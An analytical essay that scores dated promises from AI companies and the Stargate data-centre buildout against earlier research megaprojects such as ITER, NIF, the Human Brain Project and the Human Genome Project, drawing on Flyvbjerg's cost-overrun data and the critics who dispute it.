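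Regulation also gives companies reasons both to predict very capable AI soon and to avoid doing so. At the same event, Amodei argued for export controls on chips and said the industry might need 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2027. Both requests are more persuasive if very capable AI is close. But a company that says it will soon automate its own research also gives governments a reason to stop it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki asked for mandatory safety standards and expected voluntary slowdowns, while OpenAI kept its 2028 goal. If slowdowns happen, the company could miss that date for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities.

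Secrecy makes these promises harder to judge. Pachocki wrote that he strongly expected, "based on internal results", that progress could continue at its present speed until AI drives its own improvement, but readers can't see those results. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had no complete internal system far ahead of its public ones, yet its olympiad model was still months from release when it won gold that July. Outside forecasters who test only released models will therefore tend to be a few months behind.

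Redwood Research concluded from the code forecast that specific figures in Anthropic's formal publications are more trustworthy than Amodei's remarks in interviews, because the publications have more checks against errors. It also praised Amodei for making a short-term prediction that others could score, and worried that criticism would discourage executives from making them.

### Forecasts still open

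Several prominent forecasts can't be scored yet.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Amodei, by September 2025 | AI beats people at almost everything | 2027 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": over 50%, provisionally 65% | Before 2028 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
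| Jack Clark, Anthropic, May 2026 | AI research with no humans involved: over 60% | End of 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

DeepMind founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. According to Legg's earlier writing, "minimal" AGI should be able to do the kinds of thinking that ordinary people typically can. Hassabis means the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" (October 2026). Legg's version could therefore arrive in 2027 before Hassabis's does. Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November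 2026). In 2011, he had put the mean of his forecast for human-level AI at 2028. Fusion researchers' expected date moved by decades over a similar period.

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave a probability and a deadline, so its forecast is easier to score than most. The forecast is still imprecise because it covers any system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, whether or not a company lets it. Redwood Research's post from autumn 2025 gave early 2032 as the median date for full automation of research engineering at the leading company, but called a date before 2029 plausible. Research engineering is only part of what Clark describes, so the two forecasts were more than three years apart even on that easier part.

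## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table scores each programme on the five steps. It uses the goals that sponsors announced, even where they later adopted easier ones.

| Programme | Promised money | Spent money | Built capacity | Technical milestone | Promised benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Brain Project | €1 billion | €607 million | Data and computing platform | Simulated human brain by 2023: missed | Drug tests on the simulation: missed |
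| BRAIN Initiative | $2 billion requested for FY2022–25 | $2.02 billion | New recording tools | A million neurons by 2028: number reached in 2021 | Explanation of mental function by 2025: missed |
| US fusion plan of 1976 | $15.5 billion proposed, never committed | At most 60% of the plan to 1990 | One large tokamak, late | Demonstration reactor by 1998: missed | Fusion power: missed |
| ITER | Contributions from seven members | Far above early estimates | Start-up moved from 2016 to 2035 | Fusion energy moved from about 2020 to 2039 | Design knowledge for power plants: still to come |
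| NIF | $2.1 billion | $3.5 billion | 2009 instead of 2002 | Ignition in 2022 instead of 2012 | Weapons research: partly met; power plant: missed |
| Fifth Generation | No fixed sum | ¥54 billion | Parallel inference machines | Large-scale knowledge processing: prototypes only | A stronger Japanese computer industry: missed |
| Strategic Computing | $648–730 million requested | $1 billion | Parallel computers | General expert systems and machine vision: missed | Three military applications: one worked |
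| Human Genome Project | $3 billion | $2.7 billion (1991 prices) | Sequencing centres | Sequence in 2003, two years early | Tailored prevention by 2010: missed |
| OpenAI and Stargate | $500 billion | $31 billion in working buildings, more in unfinished ones | 1.2 of 10 GW after 22 of 48 months | Research intern by September 2026: on time, easier definition | Too early to score |

Lack of money was the first problem for the American fusion plan, because Congress never funded the programme that the 1998 date assumed. The Human Brain Project also ran short of money, but it probably couldn't have reached its goal even with a full budget. ITER and NIF got their money, but their machines fell years behind schedule. NIF's physicists then needed thirteen more years to learn how real capsules implode.

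The science wasn't ready in three cases. The Human Brain Project lacked data on the brain's wiring, and both computing programmes lacked a general method for machine reasoning. The Human Genome Project and the BRAIN Initiative hit their numerical targets early, but the benefits didn't follow on time. Stargate hasn't clearly failed at any step, though several of its sites are behind schedule.

Of the eight older programmes, two reached their main technical milestone on time. None delivered its whole promised benefit on time.

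### How typical are these failures?

Eight famous programmes are too few to generalise from. Flyvbjerg and colleagues at Oxford hold the largest collection of project records, covering more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives figures from an interview with one of those colleagues, Alexander Budzier. Half the projects finished on or under budget, 8% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reported nearly the same shares, 8.5% and 0.5%, when the collection held about 16,000 projects.

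On these figures, only one in sixteen of the projects that kept to both budget and schedule also delivered its benefits. Budzier's example is a German supermarket chain that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won industry awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't suit the business.

Very large projects do worse on cost. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2014 that nine out of ten megaprojects overran their budgets, and estimated that about one in a thousand succeeds on cost, schedule and benefits together. He got this estimate by multiplying three chances of one in ten, which assumes the three outcomes are independent. But he also explains in the same paper that delays raise costs and reduce benefits. Projects that succeed on one measure are therefore more likely to succeed on the others, so the true share is probably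 higher than one in a thousand.

Cost overruns vary widely by type of project. According to ENR's *Study*, a trade-press account of Flyvbjerg's later work, average overruns ranged from 24% for highways to 85% for dams. The Lowy Institute, summarising Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, lists solar, wind and roads among the project types least prone to extreme overruns, and nuclear power, defence and information technology (IT) among the worst. The Economist similarly distinguishes projects that repeat a standard unit many times from large one-off projects. ITER and NIF belong to the second group.

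IT projects usually go fairly well but occasionally go extremely badly. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun and finished 24% late. But 18% overran by more than 25%, compared with about 1% under a normal distribution. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, examined 5,392 IT projects and found that overruns follow a power law, so extreme cases are much more common than under a normal distribution. They suggest this happens because a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it, and they reproduced the pattern in a simulation. The projects cost $56.5 billion in total, an average of about $10 million each, so most were far smaller than any research flagship.

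These extreme overruns account for most of the average. The strategy+business article *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports from the 2023 book that 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and that those projects overran by 447% on average. Even if every other project had finished on budget, the average overrun across all projects would be about 80%.

### What the critics dispute

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that honest forecasting errors can produce consistent overruns. Flyvbjerg has argued that honest mistakes would not lean so consistently in one direction, so planners must be fooling themselves or others. Suppose, however, that three equally good projects will each cost $100 million, and their planners honestly estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but a government that picks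 the project with the lowest estimate will get an overrun of 25%, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that a stricter selection rule makes the bias larger, but that the selected projects are still better on average than projects chosen at random. The winner of a tough contest like the European Commission's may well be a good project, but its promises will tend to be more inflated than the average entrant's, even if nobody lied.

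The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish transport investments through successive national plans. Average estimates rose by 28% between early and late planning, but costs rose by only about 7% between the final go-ahead and completion. A manager might fairly be judged against the estimate at the final go-ahead, but anyone who relied on the first announcement should measure from the first estimate.

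*Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) covers all 138 major road schemes that England completed between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4%, and 42% of the schemes came in on or under budget. Of the 131 schemes with data on benefits, 93% were worth at least what they cost. Chapman objects that outsiders can't check Flyvbjerg's results because the underlying data are closed. Flyvbjerg owns a consulting company in the field, which is another reason to open the data.

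England's roads are a favourable test, however, because builders have made roads for centuries and a median barely reflects rare disasters like those in Flyvbjerg's IT studies. In Eliasson's Swedish figures, too, most estimates changed little and a minority rose enormously.

The dispute over motives is harder to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, argue against the claim that delusion and deception explain the underestimates. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they accept that overruns are common but consider Flyvbjerg's sample unrepresentative and see no evidence of lying. The NIF audit documents at least one misleading account, the assurances that Livermore's laser director gave Congress, but one case can't show that deception is the usual cause.

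The critics make a good case against the claim that nearly every project goes badly. But neither side's data directly measure whether research succeeds. The collection's benefit figures for transport mostly count traffic in the first year of use. Unlike a road, which can carry cars once it is finished, a completed laser may still fail to achieve ignition.

### Studies of forecasts and of funding

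In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to set a date too late as too early. Those from government documents needed more interpretation than others but came true about as often, which is mild evidence that official backing adds little to accuracy.

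Computing forecasts were more accurate than most, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why. An older study found a similar pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they expected by 2000. Richard Albright later had eight experts score the list, in a study described by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, and fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in the underlying components.

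Kott and Perconti (2018) also reached a favourable verdict in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rating the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 as quite high. The evidence is still thin. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked for systematic studies of long-range forecasts and found only a few, with serious limitations. It commissioned another, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which set out to check at least 400 forecasts, but found that hard to learn from as well. None of these studies compares forecasts that came with a large budget against similar forecasts that didn't, which is the comparison needed to judge the value of an announcement.

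*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) estimates how NIH funding affects patenting by private firms. It relies on quirks in how NIH ranks grant applications, which give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 additional patents. At that rate, the BRAIN Initiative's $2.02 billion for FY2022 to FY2025 would lead to about 545 patents. That is a useful return, but the estimate doesn't show whether any of those patents will cover a working treatment for depression by 2035.

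Steady progress can also require growing effort. Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The trend held because the industry kept hiring. A forecaster who extends a trend is therefore also assuming that the effort behind it will keep growing. But the study measures the effort needed to continue along a known path, and it doesn't show how far away a new kind of machine is.

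### The projects missing from the list

People remember spectacular failures, and a collection of case studies on misleading announcements is bound to contain many of them. Apollo is the obvious omission. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and astronauts landed in July 1969. Adding it to the table would raise the share of technical milestones met on time from two in eight to three in nine. Apollo also had an unusually short chain, because the landing itself brought most of the promised benefit, which was to beat the Soviet Union. (The Manhattan Project, another favourite example, doesn't belong on the list at all, since the government kept it secret.)

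Advocates, by contrast, select successes. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners' ignorance of difficulties is useful because people find creative solutions once they have started. According to Flyvbjerg, Hirschman studied only 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. Flyvbjerg himself tried to collect enough successful megaprojects for a statistical study but found too few.

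Projects that did roughly what they promised, without drama, are probably missing from both kinds of list. The only way to fix this is to record every announcement in a field when it appears and score them all later.

### What the better forecasts had in common

Four features seem likely to make a dated promise reliable. The next table gives a judgement on each for the same eight programmes.

| Programme | Countable target | Known method | Falling unit costs | Constraint correctly diagnosed | Milestone on time |
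| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BRAIN Initiative's recording tools | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Mostly | Yes |
| Human Brain Project | Partly | No | For computing, not for data | No | No |
| US fusion plan of 1976 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| ITER | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| NIF | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | For ordinary chips | No | No |
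| Strategic Computing | Partly | No | For computing | No | No |

A countable target does little by itself to help a project succeed. NIF had a clear definition of ignition, but that only made the miss obvious. Falling costs help when they apply to the scarce input. Computing became cheaper throughout the Human Brain Project, but the project lacked enough measurements. Whether a project correctly identified its constraint matches the outcomes best, but it is also the hardest column to fill in beforehand. In 2012, for example, Markram would probably have answered yes in all four columns, including this one.

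Outsiders' forecasts were often more accurate than the announcements. Neuroscientists doubted the brain simulation, the JASON reviewers doubted early ignition, and McCarthy saw that the Fifth Generation project lacked ideas about common sense. The genome project's critics were wrong, though. Because the pattern is based on eight cases and four features chosen in hindsight, it can help readers decide what to check but can't be used to estimate a probability.

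### Where AI looks like the older programmes

AI companies have moved their goals much as earlier sponsors did. OpenAI dropped proposing follow-up experiments from its "research intern" goal before declaring success, and Stargate changed from a new company into a name for almost any data centre serving OpenAI. Gigawatts and test scores can be measured directly, but claims to have reached "artificial general intelligence" or built an "automated researcher" can be checked only against a test fixed in advance, which the companies mostly haven't set.

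The organizations also judge their own results. OpenAI defined what counted as an "intern", measured its own progress and announced the outcome, just as NIF's managers could report that they had completed 84 of 86 milestones even though the facility had not achieved ignition. The comparison is weaker for released models, because anyone can test them.

Data-centre construction is slipping in a familiar way. In April 2026 about 40% of US data-centre projects due that year risked finishing more than three months late, according to Delfineo (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. More than 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not started. Some may have started in the eight months since, but large sites usually take two years or more to build, so these would have to finish faster than usual to open in 2027. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* adds that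 the Stargate partners halted planned sites in Britain and Norway.

Costs are rising as well. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, reports that the developer of Stargate's Michigan campus estimated $7 billion when it announced the project in 2025 and $16 billion when it secured financing in April 2026. The developer didn't explain the gap, so the two figures may cover different things. If they cover the same things, the cost rose 129%, a larger overrun than the average for dams.

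These delays are still short by the standards of research megaprojects. A three-month slip on a two-year build is a 12.5% delay, while Flyvbjerg gives an average of 45% for dams. A data centre is also more repeatable than ITER. Abilene, for example, consists of eight similar buildings, so each crew can learn from the one before.

### Where AI looks different

AI developers have a known method, and they can fit the relation between compute and prediction error on small training runs before paying for a large one, whereas NIF's designers had to trust simulations of conditions that no laser had yet produced. AI capability scores have also risen faster than outside forecasters expected, including the superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress toward a mathematics gold medal.

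Fusion also made impressive progress until the next machine cost billions and required a treaty. AI doesn't seem close to that point. Sites such as Abilene are already far larger than most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs required, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. AI progress could still slow, but a shortage of machines large enough for the next training run is unlikely to be the cause soon.

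Each increment of AI spending also produces something usable. Two buildings at Abilene were running while crews finished the other six, and a company can sell a model that is only slightly better than the last one. ITER with half its tokamak would produce no fusion. This is probably the most important difference, because it lets companies find out early whether more spending is working. It applies less to the boldest promises. A research agent that needs help with half its tasks saves researchers a lot of time but doesn't replace them, and the last few percentage points of reliability may take the longest to achieve.

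Customers provide another check that the older programmes lacked. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion was about two-thirds of the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on compute that year. Users were paying for what models could already do, which is better evidence of a benefit than a ministry's press release. Investors covered the rest based on what models might do later, much as governments funded the flagship programmes.

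The wider economic benefit remains uncertain. Budzier puts the gain from generative AI at roughly 40% for individual workers but only about 5% for whole companies. These figures come from a podcast and deserve little weight, but the gap between them fits the pattern of the older cases at the last step.

Several AI companies are pursuing similar goals, so the failure of one wouldn't stop the field, and a rival can expose an exaggerated claim by releasing something better. Celera had that effect on the genome project. But the AI companies depend on similar methods, the same chip makers and the same strained power grids, so a problem with any of these could delay them all.

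Through the same winner's curse, competition also distorts the dates that reach the public, even when every laboratory is honest. Suppose five laboratories estimate the date of a milestone, and their estimates run from 2028 to 2032 and average 2030, the true date. Journalists who report the earliest estimate, and investors who back it, will be working with a date two years too early.

The diagnosis of the constraint is the least settled of the four features. Electric power is probably the constraint on new sites. Researchers disagree about how much progress in the models depends on chips and how much on ideas, but AI companies are spending heavily on both. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the view that a missing idea already blocks the field. A missing idea could still prevent AI from moving from assisting researchers to replacing them, and OpenAI's own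 figures show that agents need frequent help.

According to Budzier, the strongest warning sign of a cost disaster is a team calling its project unique, because the team then stops learning from comparable projects. The differences above are reasons to expect faster technical progress from AI than from fusion or brain simulation, but not to expect construction, such as a substation in Texas, to finish on time.
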